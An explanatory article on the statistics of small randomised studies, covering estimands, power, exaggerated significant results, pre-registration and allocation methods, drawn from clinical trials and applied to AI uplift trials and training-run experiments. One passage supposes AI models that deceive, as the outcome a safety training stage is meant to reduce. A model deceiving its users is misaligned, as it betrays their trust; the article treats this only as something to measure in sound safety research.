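# Drawing conclusions from small randomised comparisons in clinical trials and AI evaluation

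## What random assignment does, and the terms of a small trial

A randomised comparison is a study in which chance decides who gets a treatment and who gets the alternative. Doctors have used such studies since the 1940s to find out whether drugs and therapies work. AI researchers now use them to test whether access to an AI system changes what people can do, or whether a new way of training a model makes it safer. Many of these studies are small, with groups of a few to a few dozen people, tasks or trained models, usually because each extra one is expensive or hard to find. Most of the rules for running and interpreting them come from clinical trials, and it isn't obvious which of those rules suit AI.

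### Ten people with two outcomes each

Suppose ten people with insomnia volunteer for a trial. Five will take a six-week course of behavioural therapy, five will get a leaflet about sleep, and a draw decides who gets which. The outcome is the average number of hours each person sleeps per night in the final week.

Each person has two *potential outcomes*, the hours she would sleep after the course and the hours she would sleep after the leaflet. The effect of the course on her is the difference between them. Nobody can observe that difference, because she cannot both take the course and not take it during the same six weeks. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a term from the statistician Paul Holland. The trial here is invented, so the table can show both outcomes.

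| Person | Hours after leaflet | Hours after course | Effect of course | Group drawn | Hours observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | leaflet | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | course | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | leaflet | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | leaflet | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 | course | 7 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | leaflet | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 | course | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 | course | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | course | 9 |
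| 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | leaflet | 7 |
| Average | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | | |

The course adds an hour on average, though it does nothing for three of the ten. Real researchers would see only the last two columns. They would report an average of 6.6 hours in the course group and 4.6 in the leaflet group, a difference of 2.0 hours, which is twice the true average effect. The draw was done properly, but by chance it put the better sleepers on the course. Those five would have averaged 5.4 hours even with the leaflet, against 4.6 for the others, which accounts for 0.8 of the 2.0 hours. The other 1.2 hours is the effect of the course on these five, who also happened to respond slightly better than the ten as a whole.

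If the ten had chosen for themselves instead of being assigned by the draw, the five worst sleepers (persons 1 to 5) might have signed up for the course. They would then have slept 5.0 hours afterwards and the leaflet group 6.2, so a helpful course would have looked harmful. A thousand volunteers who chose in the same way would have produced the same wrong answer, because bad sleep, their reason for taking the course, also affects the outcome.

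Random assignment removes that link. Ten people can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and a random draw makes each split equally likely. Averaged over all 252 splits, the difference between the groups is exactly 1.0 hour, the true average effect. Jerzy Neyman proved in 1923 that these two averages are equal whatever the potential outcomes are; the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out the theorem. But the theorem describes the average over all splits, and researchers get only one. In 49 of the 252 splits, the course appears to have no effect or to do harm, and in another 49 it appears to add two hours or more.

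The same goes for the balance between the groups. In 136 of the 252 splits, one group starts at least 0.8 hours ahead, so a head start that large is more likely than not in a trial this small. Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, stress that even successful randomisation gives perfectly balanced groups only in the long run. They advise against the common practice of testing for significant baseline differences to show that randomisation "worked". If the assignment was truly random, any difference at the start arose by chance, so there is nothing to test. A difference in some characteristic matters if that characteristic also predicts the outcome, and the analysis can then adjust for it.

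### The statistical terms

The *estimand* is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Defining it means specifying the effect, the outcome, the people and the comparison. In the sleep trial, it is the average effect of the course, compared with the leaflet, on hours slept in the final week among these ten people. Harrer and colleagues would also state how to count people who drop out of the course halfway, usually in the group the draw assigned them to. The *estimate* is the number calculated from the data, here 2.0 hours.

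The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and its expected value over repetitions of the study. Over the 252 splits it is 0.98 hours, about as large as the effect itself. Real researchers can't compute that figure and have to work from the spread within each group. The variances of the observed hours are 4.8 in the course group and 2.3 in the leaflet group, which gives

$$\sqrt{4.8/5 + 2.3/5} = 1.19 \text{ hours.}$$

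The gap between 1.19 and 0.98 is partly luck and partly built into the estimate. The true standard error also depends on how much the effect varies from person to person, which no data show because we see only one outcome for each person. *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments* (2024) recounts Neyman's solution, a formula for the squared standard error that is right on average if the effect is the same for everyone and too large on average otherwise. For these ten people, the formula gives 1.02 on average, slightly above the true value of 0.96.

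A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For two groups of five, the conventional method takes the estimate plus or minus 2.31 standard errors, which here gives a range from −0.7 to 4.7 hours. This range contains the true value of 1.0, but it also contains zero and many effects far larger than a sleep clinic would expect.

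The *p-value* is the probability, if there were no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the course made no difference to anyone, each person would have slept the observed number of hours in either group, and a different draw would only have changed the group labels on those values. A randomisation test relabels the ten values in all 252 possible ways. Of these, 44 give a gap of two hours or more in either direction, so the p-value is 44/252, or 0.17. In *The population model and the randomisation model of statistical inference*, Vanhove (2025) points out that the inference concerns the ten people in the study, since only their assignment was random, and that researchers easily forget this. Judging whether the course would help other people with insomnia requires knowledge about insomnia as well as statistics.

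By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A *false positive* is a significant result where no effect exists. If the course had no effect, up to one trial in twenty would still produce one. A *false negative* is a failure to reach significance where an effect does exist. The table shows that the sleep trial is a false negative, though its researchers could never know this. *Power* is the probability that a study reaches significance when an effect of a stated size exists. For a true effect of one hour and two groups of five from a population that varies as much as these ten people do, the standard formula gives a power of about 14%. Reaching the customary 80% would take a little over forty people in each group. With so little power, the researchers would be wrong to conclude from their result that the course doesn't work.

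All of this concerns chance error, which differs from one draw to the next and, unlike *bias*, cancels out over many. FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the American edition of an international guideline, defines bias as the systematic tendency of anything in the design, conduct, analysis or interpretation of a trial to make the estimate deviate from the true effect. The self-chosen groups above are an example. The guideline also warns that the size of a bias can't be measured directly. Neither a confidence interval nor a p-value allows for it.

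An analysis is *confirmatory* if the researchers state the hypothesis before they see the data and then test it. It is *exploratory* if the data may influence the choice of what to test. If the sleep researchers had planned to compare hours slept, and noticed afterwards that the women on the course woke less often, that observation would be exploratory. A trial may contain both kinds of analysis, provided its plan keeps them separate. Under E9, exploratory trials can't serve as formal proof that a drug works, but they can add to the total evidence and suggest what to test next.

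### Where randomised trials come from

Neyman's 1923 dissertation was the first work to give potential outcomes an explicit notation, according to *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (2014). The British statistician Ronald Fisher, whose book *The Design of Experiments* appeared in 1935, made the case for actually drawing lots in experiments. In the book's best-known example, reprinted in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a lady claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to divide them into the two sets of four. There are 70 ways to do this, so she has a 1 in 70 chance of getting everything right by guessing. If she mistook one cup of each kind, her result would be unconvincing, because guessing does that well or better 17 times in 70. Fisher argued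 that a larger experiment is more sensitive, and with twelve cups she could make the same mistakes and still have a convincing result, because guessing does that well or better only 37 times in 924.

His argument for the random order matters most here. No experimenter can make the cups alike in everything but the milk. The thickness of the china varies, and the tea cools as the tasting goes on. He wrote that the causes that might influence her answers are innumerable. But if chance assigns the treatments, the 1 in 70 figure holds whatever those causes are.

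The landmark randomised trial in medicine is the British Medical Research Council's trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis of the lungs, published in 1948. Crofton, one of the doctors who ran it, describes it in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004). Numbered envelopes held cards marked S for streptomycin or C for control, in an order taken from random numbers. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 15 of the 52 on bed rest alone. Three specialists graded the chest X-rays without knowing who had received the drug.

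Yoshioka (1998), in *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin*, thinks the trial was less novel than its reputation suggests. In 1931 a team in Detroit had tossed a coin to decide which of two matched groups, 24 patients in all, would get a gold compound. A single toss allows only two possible assignments, so the experiment was very weak. Yoshioka also finds that the motives in 1946 were practical as well as scientific. Streptomycin was scarce and the public was demanding it, and using sealed envelopes relieved doctors of having to decide who got it. The envelopes also protected the comparison by concealing the next assignment. Under the older practice of treating every second patient, a doctor knew what the next patient would receive and might admit or refuse her accordingly.

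Fifty years later, E9 turned this experience into common principles for companies seeking to market drugs in Europe, Japan and the United States. It mainly addresses the large confirmatory trials late in a drug's development, but asks researchers to apply its principles as far as possible to earlier and smaller trials.

### What more participants would cure

The streptomycin trial had 107 patients, graders who did not know the assignment, and a main outcome, death, that required little judgement. A small trial has few units (a unit is whatever chance assigns independently; in the streptomycin trial, a patient). Its outcomes often depend on the judgement of people who know the assignment, and its researchers often make many comparisons at once.

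More data would fix only the shortage of units. If the trial had a thousand people instead of ten, with a hundred like each person in the table, the standard error would fall from 0.98 to about 0.09 hours, and a one-hour effect would be easy to detect.

Enlarging a trial does not remove the bias that arises when people who know the assignment judge the outcome. Suppose the outcome comes from sleep diaries, and people who have put six weeks into a course overstate their sleep by half an hour. The estimates then centre on 1.5 hours rather than the true 1.0. Random variation would hide this error in a trial of ten, but in a trial of a thousand the confidence interval would run from roughly 1.3 to 1.7 and exclude the true value.

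Larger groups also don't reduce the risk of false positives from making many comparisons. If the researchers record twenty unrelated outcomes and the course affects none of them, the chance that at least one reaches significance is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, with ten people or with a thousand. The spurious effects will be smaller in the larger trial but just as numerous. A new trial would help if it tested only the outcome that looked promising in the old one.

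### Three kinds of AI study

The same problems arise in AI research, in studies with quite different designs. In an *uplift trial*, researchers measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. For example, thirty biology students plan a laboratory procedure, researchers randomly choose fifteen of them to have access to an AI model, and experts score the plans. In a model comparison, two AI models attempt the same forty programming problems, and researchers count how many each one solves. In a test of a safety intervention, researchers train a model ten times, five of them with an extra stage meant to discourage deception, and measure how often each resulting model deceives.

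Only the study of the students is a trial in the clinical sense. Each student has two potential outcomes, and chance determines which one the researchers see. Everything said about the ten insomniacs also applies to the students.

When two models attempt the same problems, we can see how both did on every problem, so there is no need to assign problems at random. The comparison still depends on chance, because other problems could have been chosen instead of those forty and because a model's answers vary when it attempts the same problem twice.

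Training runs fall in between. A run is one complete training of a model from a given random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made along the way. Researchers can randomly choose which runs get the extra stage, then compare two groups of five much as in the sleep trial. But they create their units instead of recruiting them, and they can start two runs from the same seed, one with the extra stage and one without. That brings them closer to seeing both potential outcomes than any doctor can get with a patient.

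## Fixing the question, the analysis and the sample size in advance

In the sleep trial, everyone finished and the researchers had only one outcome to analyse. In real trials, some participants stop attending, start taking sleeping pills or lose their sleep diaries, and researchers have to decide how to count them. If they decide after seeing the results, the results will probably influence the decision. So they should write a plan before the draw, starting with the estimand, which is the exact effect they want to estimate.

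### The estimand

"The effect of the course on sleep" is too vague to be an estimand. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) explains how to make it precise. The addendum extends the E9 guideline from ICH, the council through which drug regulators agree on common rules. Researchers specify the treatments, the people, the outcome and the summary that turns individual outcomes into one comparison, such as a difference in means. They also state how the estimand deals with *intercurrent events*. These happen after treatment starts and either change what the outcome means, such as quitting the course or taking another drug, or prevent the outcome from existing, such as death.

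ICH describes five strategies for such events. Suppose some people stop attending the sleep course after two weeks.

| Strategy | Effect the researchers estimate |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The effect of being assigned to the course, whether or not people keep attending |
| Hypothetical | The effect if nobody had stopped attending |
| Composite | The effect on a redefined outcome that counts stopping as a failure |
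| While on treatment | The effect on sleep up to the point where people stop |
| Principal stratum | The effect among people who would stay to the end if assigned to the course |

A clinic deciding whether to offer the course would want the treatment policy effect, since some of its own patients will quit too. A therapist who wants to know whether the exercises work might prefer the hypothetical effect. But nobody observed how the quitters would have slept if they had stayed, so estimating that effect takes strong assumptions. The principal stratum effect has a similar problem, because nobody can tell which members of the leaflet group would have stayed on the course. ICH warns against comparing only the people who completed each treatment. People who complete a demanding course may differ from those who finish reading a leaflet, and the comparison would mix any such difference with the effect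 of the treatment.

In an uplift trial, the most likely intercurrent event is that students in the control group use an AI model anyway. The treatment policy strategy then estimates the effect of providing one more model to people who can already find others. That is the relevant effect for a company deciding whether to release the model. Researchers would need the hypothetical strategy, or a control group that can't access any AI model, to measure the total effect of AI.

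Comparisons without human participants need the same decisions. If a model refuses a task, counting the refusal as a failure is a composite strategy, while dropping the task changes the set of tasks on which the models are compared. If a training run stops because the hardware fails, its result is missing, but if the run becomes unstable because of the extra safety stage, the instability is an effect of the treatment and the estimand should include it.

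The framework still causes difficulties in medicine. In *Topics requiring clarification*, written for an industry-sponsored working group, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) list points that were still unclear six years after ICH adopted the addendum.

### The outcome, the analysis and the dropouts

The plan names one primary outcome, on which the main conclusion will be based. "Sleep" could mean hours slept, the number of awakenings or a questionnaire score, measured after six weeks or six months. Parmar, Sydes and Morris (2016), in *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?*, advise picking the most informative of the outcomes that matter to patients and doctors. Continuous measurements usually provide the most information, followed by the time until an event, ordered categories and yes-or-no outcomes. If the sleep researchers recorded only whether each person slept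 more than the median number of hours, they would need about 57% more people to detect a small effect with the same power (assuming hours follow a bell curve). Experts who score students' plans from 0 to 100 also lose information if they report only passes and failures.

ICH wants the analysis described in enough detail that a third party could replicate it exactly. The plan therefore has to state which statistical test will be used, which baseline characteristics the analysis will adjust for and how extreme values will be handled. Writing the analysis code in advance and running it on invented data is a good way to find decisions that are still open. Adjusting for characteristics that predict the outcome is worth planning. Parmar and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 outcomes from eight studies in which adjustment raised power from 80% to between 81% and 99%. The plan should also include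 a *sensitivity analysis*, which estimates the same quantity under different assumptions.

ICH separates people who stop the treatment from people who leave the study. Someone who quits the course can still report her sleep in the final week, and the treatment policy strategy requires that report. In a trial of ten, even one missing value matters. Suppose person 9, who slept nine hours after the course, had lost her diary. If the researchers knew only that she slept between three and nine hours, the difference between the groups could be anything from 0.8 to 2.0 hours. So the researchers should state in the plan how they will follow up people who stop, what would justify excluding anyone, and how they will handle values that are still missing.

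The researchers then deposit the plan in a dated public registry before the first participant enrols. They may still change it later, but readers can see what changed and when. Registration protects less well in AI research without human participants. A clinic would struggle to run a trial in secret and then recruit the same patients again, whereas an AI lab can train ten models, look at the results and then register the experiment as if it hadn't happened yet. To rule this out, readers would need an independent record of when the runs took place.

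### Why flexible choices do more damage in small trials

Suppose the sleep researchers had no exclusion rule. They notice that person 2, who slept only three hours despite the course, missed half the sessions, so they leave her out. The difference between the groups rises from 2.0 to 2.9 hours. There are 126 ways to divide the remaining nine people into groups of four and five, and only 5 of them give a difference at least that large in either direction. The p-value falls from 0.17 to 0.04, so excluding one person for a plausible reason has made the result significant.

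In a trial with a hundred times as many people, leaving out one person would change the difference by less than half a minute. A rule that removed a fifth of the course group could change the difference as much as in the small trial, but the researchers would have to justify leaving out a hundred people.

Two defensible analyses of the same data, such as one that adjusts for age and one that doesn't, usually give somewhat different estimates. If the difference is due only to chance, it shrinks as the trial grows, so researchers with a small trial have a wider range of estimates to choose from. They can end up with a convenient one without being dishonest, because each decision can look reasonable once they know what result it gives.

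### How many participants

The sample size depends on the effect the researchers want to detect (δ), the standard deviation of the outcome within each group (σ), the significance threshold and the power. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

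If the true effect is δ, the estimates from repeated trials form a bell curve around δ, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below δ. The trial has 80% power when that point coincides with the threshold for significance:

$$\delta - 0.84\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n} = 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the general formula

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

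where $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84 in this case. That makes $n$ roughly 16σ²/δ². For people like the ten insomniacs, σ is about 1.6 hours, so detecting an effect of one hour takes 41 people per group. The true requirement is about one person higher, because the researchers also have to estimate σ from the data.

Since the formula divides by the square of the effect, an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Dropouts can also increase the number needed by shrinking the effect. If a fifth of the course group quit and get no benefit, the treatment policy effect falls from 1.0 to 0.8 hours, and each group needs 63 people instead of 41. ICH says that researchers who have allowed for such events in the target effect and the variance don't usually need to add people for expected withdrawals.

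Often the number of participants is fixed and the useful calculation runs the other way:

$$\delta = (z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

For two groups of five insomniacs, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power is 2.8 hours, or 3.2 using an exact calculation for such small groups. For two groups of 15 biology students, it is about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average student above 84% of the control group. If AI access helps the students less than that, the trial will probably not detect it. These figures depend on guesses about σ and δ, which can be wrong, as they were in a 2025 laboratory trial of people using AI.

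### Why significant results from small trials exaggerate

Low power also makes the results that reach significance overstate the effect. Suppose the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations and each group has ten people. The standard error is about 0.45 standard deviations and the power is about 18%, so most trials of this design miss the effect. The threshold for significance is 2.10 standard errors, so a trial detects the effect only if the observed difference is above about 0.94 standard deviations, nearly twice the true difference.

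| People per group | Power | Smallest significant difference (standard deviations) | Average significant estimate divided by the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 60% | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 80% | 0.35 | 1.1 |

In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude. They also defined a type S error, a significant result with the wrong sign. With a true difference of 0.5 and ten people per group, fewer than one significant result in a hundred has the wrong sign. If the true difference is 0.2, the power drops to 7%, the average significant estimate is about five times too large, and roughly one significant result in eight has the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating both errors from an effect size based on outside evidence, because the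 trial's own estimate may be exaggerated.

Low power also makes a significant result less likely to reflect a real effect. If researchers test 100 treatments, of which 20 work, then with 80% power they find 16 of the 20. The 80 useless treatments produce about four false positives, so four in five significant results are real. With 18% power they find about four of the 20 and still get about four false positives, so only about half are real. Button and colleagues made this argument about neuroscience in *Power failure* (2013) and estimated the median study's power at about 21%.

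### What a pilot can and can't tell

Researchers often run a small pilot and use its estimated effect to plan the main trial. With ten people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.94 standard deviations either side of the estimate, which is too wide to plan with. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, about one such pilot in eight will show no benefit or even harm, and the researchers may abandon a treatment that works.

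A pilot that overestimates the effect by chance leads researchers to make the main trial too small. If it shows a standardised difference of 0.94, the sample-size formula gives 18 people per group. The trial actually needs 64 per group, and with 18 its power is only about 31%. Researchers are more likely to continue after a promising pilot, so the effects they use for planning tend to be too large. The pilot's standard deviation is a somewhat safer guide, but it is still rough. Its confidence interval is consistent with a required sample size between about 0.6 and 2.2 times the calculated one.

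Parmar and colleagues suggest basing a realistic target effect on trials of the same therapy in other diseases, then of related therapies in the same disease, and then of the same therapy at other stages of the disease, where early results may be too optimistic. The target effect must also be large enough to matter to patients and doctors. If researchers can't agree on an effect that is both realistic and worthwhile, Parmar and colleagues would question whether the treatment deserves a trial.

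A pilot is more useful for checking that the study works. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends trying out the full protocol on people who won't take part in the main study. This can show whether participants understand the instructions, whether graders agree, and whether the tasks are so easy or so hard that everyone gets the same score.

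### When the ideal number is out of reach

When a trial can recruit only some of the people it needs, Parmar and colleagues recommend first trying to recruit more people or learn more from each of them. Researchers can do this by involving other hospitals and countries, relaxing the entry criteria, or recruiting and following patients for longer.

If that isn't enough, they should reconsider the design within the usual statistical conventions. They can test a treatment that differs more from the control, or choose a more informative outcome. They can also raise the target effect, but only if the larger effect is plausible. Otherwise, the larger target is what Parmar and colleagues call "effectively low power for a realistic difference in disguise". Lowering the power is another option, but Parmar and colleagues advise against it for rare diseases.

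The less conventional options come only after these. Researchers can test only for benefit, accept a higher rate of false positives, allow for baseline characteristics when calculating the sample size, or use evidence from related diseases. They can also randomise the same patient again for a later episode, if the treatment is short and its effects don't carry over.

Parmar and colleagues apply this to EURAMOS-1, an international trial in osteosarcoma, a bone cancer with 150 to 200 new cases a year in the UK. One comparison tested adding interferon to chemotherapy. Its target was a hazard ratio of 0.63, meaning that patients on interferon would suffer events such as relapse or death at 63% of the control group's rate. Parmar and colleagues consider that optimistic and prefer 0.70. The table shows how much this increases the required sample size and how later changes, each added to the ones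 before, reduce it again.

| Design | Patients | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, target 0.63 | 576 | 147 |
| Target 0.70 | 929 | 250 |
| Six more months of follow-up | 820 | 250 |
| One-sided test at 5% | 646 | 197 |
| One-sided test at 8% | 527 | 161 |

The final design needs fewer patients than the original and has a more believable target. But of the 402 fewer patients it needs compared with the design in the second row, 293 are due to a lower standard of proof, because a one-sided test at 8% is as lenient towards the new treatment as a two-sided test at 16%.

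One argument for accepting a higher risk of false positives in rare-disease trials, in exchange for more power, is that patients need at least one treatment that works. If three treatments all work and each is tested in a trial with 50% power, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one trial succeeds. Missing one treatment therefore matters less in a common disease, while false positives accumulate over many trials. A rare disease may get only one trial in a decade. That trial can produce at most one false positive, but if it misses a good treatment, patients may wait years for the next chance.

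AI research mostly resembles trials in a common disease. Labs can run many experiments, so false positives will accumulate, which argues against relaxing the significance threshold. A lab that can afford only ten training runs is limited by its budget, whereas a rare-disease trial is limited by the number of patients. The lab could share the cost with other labs or train smaller models. If it trains smaller models, it would also have to argue that the result carries over to large ones.

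### Whether to run a small trial at all

Button and colleagues object to underpowered research on ethical as well as statistical grounds, because unreliable studies waste resources. The objection is more serious when people bear risks, since patients accept side effects and inconvenience partly because the results might help others. A trial with 18% power has an 82% chance of missing a real benefit, and if it does find one, it will probably mislead doctors about its size. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a commentary on the main checklist for reporting trials, calls it unethical to expose people unnecessarily to the risks of research. Its example is trials whose question had already been answered, or could have been, by a review of existing studies. The same objection seems to apply to a trial too small to answer its question.

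One defence of small trials is that for some diseases the alternative is no randomised evidence. Another is that a small trial needn't settle a question alone. The Institute of Medicine's *Small Clinical Trials* (2001) says that one trial, even a large one, often can't answer a research question, and that researchers may need to combine a small trial with other trials and laboratory studies. It adds that a formal hypothesis test may be premature in such a trial.

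Pooling can work well, since seven trials with ten people per group contain about as much information as one trial with 70 per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations with more than 80% power. But if only the significant trials are published, the pooled estimate of that same difference will be around 1.1 standard deviations, and adding more trials selected this way won't correct it. Pooling therefore works only if researchers publish every result and measure the same outcome. ICH also warns that combining trials without checking that they share an estimand can mislead. It helps to plan the pooling in advance, as the teams behind two ovarian cancer trials did when they ran the trials separately but analysed them together throughout.

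These replies are weaker for uplift trials. Biology students aren't rare, and AI models change so quickly that trials a year apart would test different treatments. Pooling their results would average over models that may no longer be in use. Training runs put no participants at risk, so the ethical objection to a small experiment is mostly about waste. A false claim that a method makes models safer could still do harm if developers relied on it.

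### What the checklists require

Two checklists cover these decisions for medical trials. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* lists 34 items for the protocol, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 for the published report. Kelly and colleagues drew on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering to write 33 guidelines for trials that randomise people to AI access. The table gives the items that concern the plan.

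| Part of the plan | Medical checklists | Additions for AI trials |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Registry, number and date; where to find the protocol and analysis plan | An account of how far the researchers kept to the plan, with deviations logged as they occur |
| Outcomes | The measurement, its form in the analysis, the method of aggregation and the time point | A single primary outcome, or a composite with justified weights; the smallest effect that matters in practice |
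| Sample size | How the researchers arrived at it, with all assumptions | A target effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if no better evidence exists |
| People analysed | Who enters each analysis, and in which group | Everyone as assigned, with the effect among those who complied as a check |
| Dropouts and missing data | Plans for follow-up after people stop treatment; the method for missing values; losses and exclusions with reasons | Exclusion rules with examples, and reviewers who apply them without knowing the assignment |
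| Changes | Important changes after the start, with reasons | Both the original and the modified analysis if the primary outcome changes |

The medical checklists set standards for reporting, so the report of a badly designed trial can satisfy every item by describing the trial's faults in full. Both groups warn against using the lists to score quality. Neither checklist requires an estimand. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that the experts considered adding an item on estimands but didn't reach a consensus. Some evidence suggests that older versions of CONSORT improved reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of more than 16,000 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items, though the review couldn't prove that endorsement was the cause.

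Nobody has comparable evidence for the AI guidelines. Kelly and colleagues say that theirs haven't yet been piloted or systematically reviewed by the community, and that no one has tested whether following them improves research. They also acknowledge that small teams may struggle to meet the requirements. The guidelines don't cover comparisons of models on a set of tasks or experiments on training runs.

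Their advice on sample size would rule out most small trials. They set a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims. At that threshold, with 80% power, the formula gives about 170 people per group for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and about 300 for an effect of 0.3. The trial of thirty biology students would have about 4% power to detect an effect of 0.4 at the same threshold.

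## Assigning at random and counting independent observations

Once the plan is in place, the researchers can assign people to groups. In the sleep trial they drew five names out of ten, which works if everyone has enrolled before the draw. In many clinical trials, patients arrive one at a time over months or years, and each needs a treatment on arrival. Researchers may also want the groups to be more alike than a plain draw would make them. The table lists the main methods of assignment.

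| Method | How it works | Gain in a small study | What the analysis must respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple randomisation | A coin toss for each person | Nobody can predict the next assignment | Groups of unequal size |
| Blocks | Equal numbers of each treatment, in random order, within every few arrivals | Equal groups, also over time | Changes in outcomes during recruitment |
| Strata | Separate blocks for, say, mild and severe insomnia | Balance on one or two strong predictors | The predictors, by adjustment |
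| Minimisation | Each person joins the group where she reduces imbalance most, usually with some chance of the opposite | Balance on more predictors than strata can handle | The predictors, by adjustment |
| Matched pairs | A coin toss within each pair of similar people | Differences between pairs cancel out | The pairing; if one member leaves, the pair is incomplete |
| Crossover | Each person gets both treatments, in random order | Each person is her own comparison | Differences between periods, and effects that carry over |
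| Repeated single-patient trials | One patient switches between treatments over several cycles, in random order | An estimate for that patient | Cycles are evidence about her, not about other patients |

### Group sizes and predictable assignments

If the sleep researchers tossed a coin for each person, they would get two groups of five only about a quarter of the time, and a split of seven to three or worse about a third of the time. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* (Berger, Bour and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the precision lost when groups are uneven. A trial of $n$ people whose groups differ in size by $D$ is as precise as an evenly split trial of $n - D^2/n$ people. Splitting ten people seven to three therefore gives the precision of 8.4 people split evenly, and splitting them eight to two gives the precision of 6.4. The average loss is one person whatever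 the size of the trial, which hardly matters for 200 people but does for ten. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* suggests that methods that force balance may be useful in trials with fewer than about 200 participants.

Trials usually keep the groups equal in size by assigning people in blocks. In a block of four, two people get the new treatment (A) and two get the control (B), in one of six orders: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BBAA, BABA or BAAB. Someone who knows the block size and the first three assignments can always work out the fourth. If the first two are the same, she can work out the last two from those alone. Wied, Razsolkov and colleagues (2026), in *Does randomization matter in rare disease clinical trials*, calculate that in 60 such blocks, between 60 and 120 of the 240 assignments are predictable, with an average of 80, or one in three.

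This undermines *allocation concealment*, which means that whoever decides on enrolment can't know a person's assignment until that person is in the trial. The sealed envelopes in the streptomycin trial served this purpose. Concealment differs from blinding, which hides the treatment after assignment. Researchers can conceal the next assignment even if everyone will later see which treatment the patient gets. But if recruiters see all the earlier treatments and the blocks are small, they can deduce what the next envelope contains. The risk is widespread in rare diseases, where Wied and colleagues found that at least 34% of 5,479 comparative trials had no blinding.

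Berger and colleagues simulated a 50-person trial of a useless treatment in which the recruiter guesses that the next person will join whichever group is smaller. She enrols someone half a standard deviation healthier than average when she expects the new treatment, and someone half a standard deviation sicker when she expects the control. With blocks of two, 38 to 40% of such trials produced a false positive. With simple randomisation the rate stayed at 5%, because her guesses were no better than chance. Wied and colleagues assumed about a fifth as much influence in a trial of 32 people, and blocks of four raised the rate only to 5.6%. The risk of a false positive therefore depends heavily on how strongly recruiters select patients, which researchers can't observe directly.

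The big stick design assigns people by fair coin toss until one group is ahead by a fixed number, such as three, and then assigns the next person to the smaller group. Of the twelve methods Berger and colleagues compared, it gave the best trade-off between balance and unpredictability. With the same recruiter, its false positive rate was about 7.5%.

In a trial of the arthritis drug etanercept, the researchers randomised 51 children in blocks of two. Each hospital had one list for children with few affected joints and another for children with many. Where one list had placebo then etanercept, the other had etanercept then placebo, so anyone who identified one child's treatment could deduce three others. The trial was double-blind at this stage, but reviewers at the US drug regulator, the FDA, judged it vulnerable to selection.

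In an uplift trial, the thirty biology students can usually all enrol before the draw, so recruiters cannot guess a student's group before enrolling them. If students join over several months, assigning them in blocks spreads both groups evenly over that time. The analysis should account for any trend in outcomes over the same period. When Berger and colleagues simulated outcomes that rose steadily during recruitment, the ordinary t-test gave false positives in only 0.1 to 2% of trials under most balancing methods, instead of the intended 5%, and lost power as a result. A randomisation test that redrew the assignments by the same method as the trial kept the rate at 5%.

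### Balancing the groups on known characteristics

Blocks equalise the number of people in each group but not how well they sleep. Stratifying can also balance one or two characteristics that predict the outcome. Four yes-or-no characteristics produce 16 strata, more than the number of people in the sleep trial, so most strata would contain one person or nobody and the blocks would never fill. This probably explains why *Directions for new developments on statistical design and analysis* calls stratification in small trials questionable, while *Handling misclassified stratification variables in the analysis of randomised trials* calls it particularly useful there.

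Minimisation can balance more characteristics because it treats each one separately. Suppose the next person is a woman over 50. The course group so far has three women and two people over 50, and the leaflet group has one woman and two people over 50. The totals are five and three, so minimisation favours the leaflet group. A recruiter could predict the assignment by doing the same sum. *An investigation of minimisation criteria* describes the usual remedy, which is to assign the person to the favoured group with a high probability, such as 80%, rather than with certainty.

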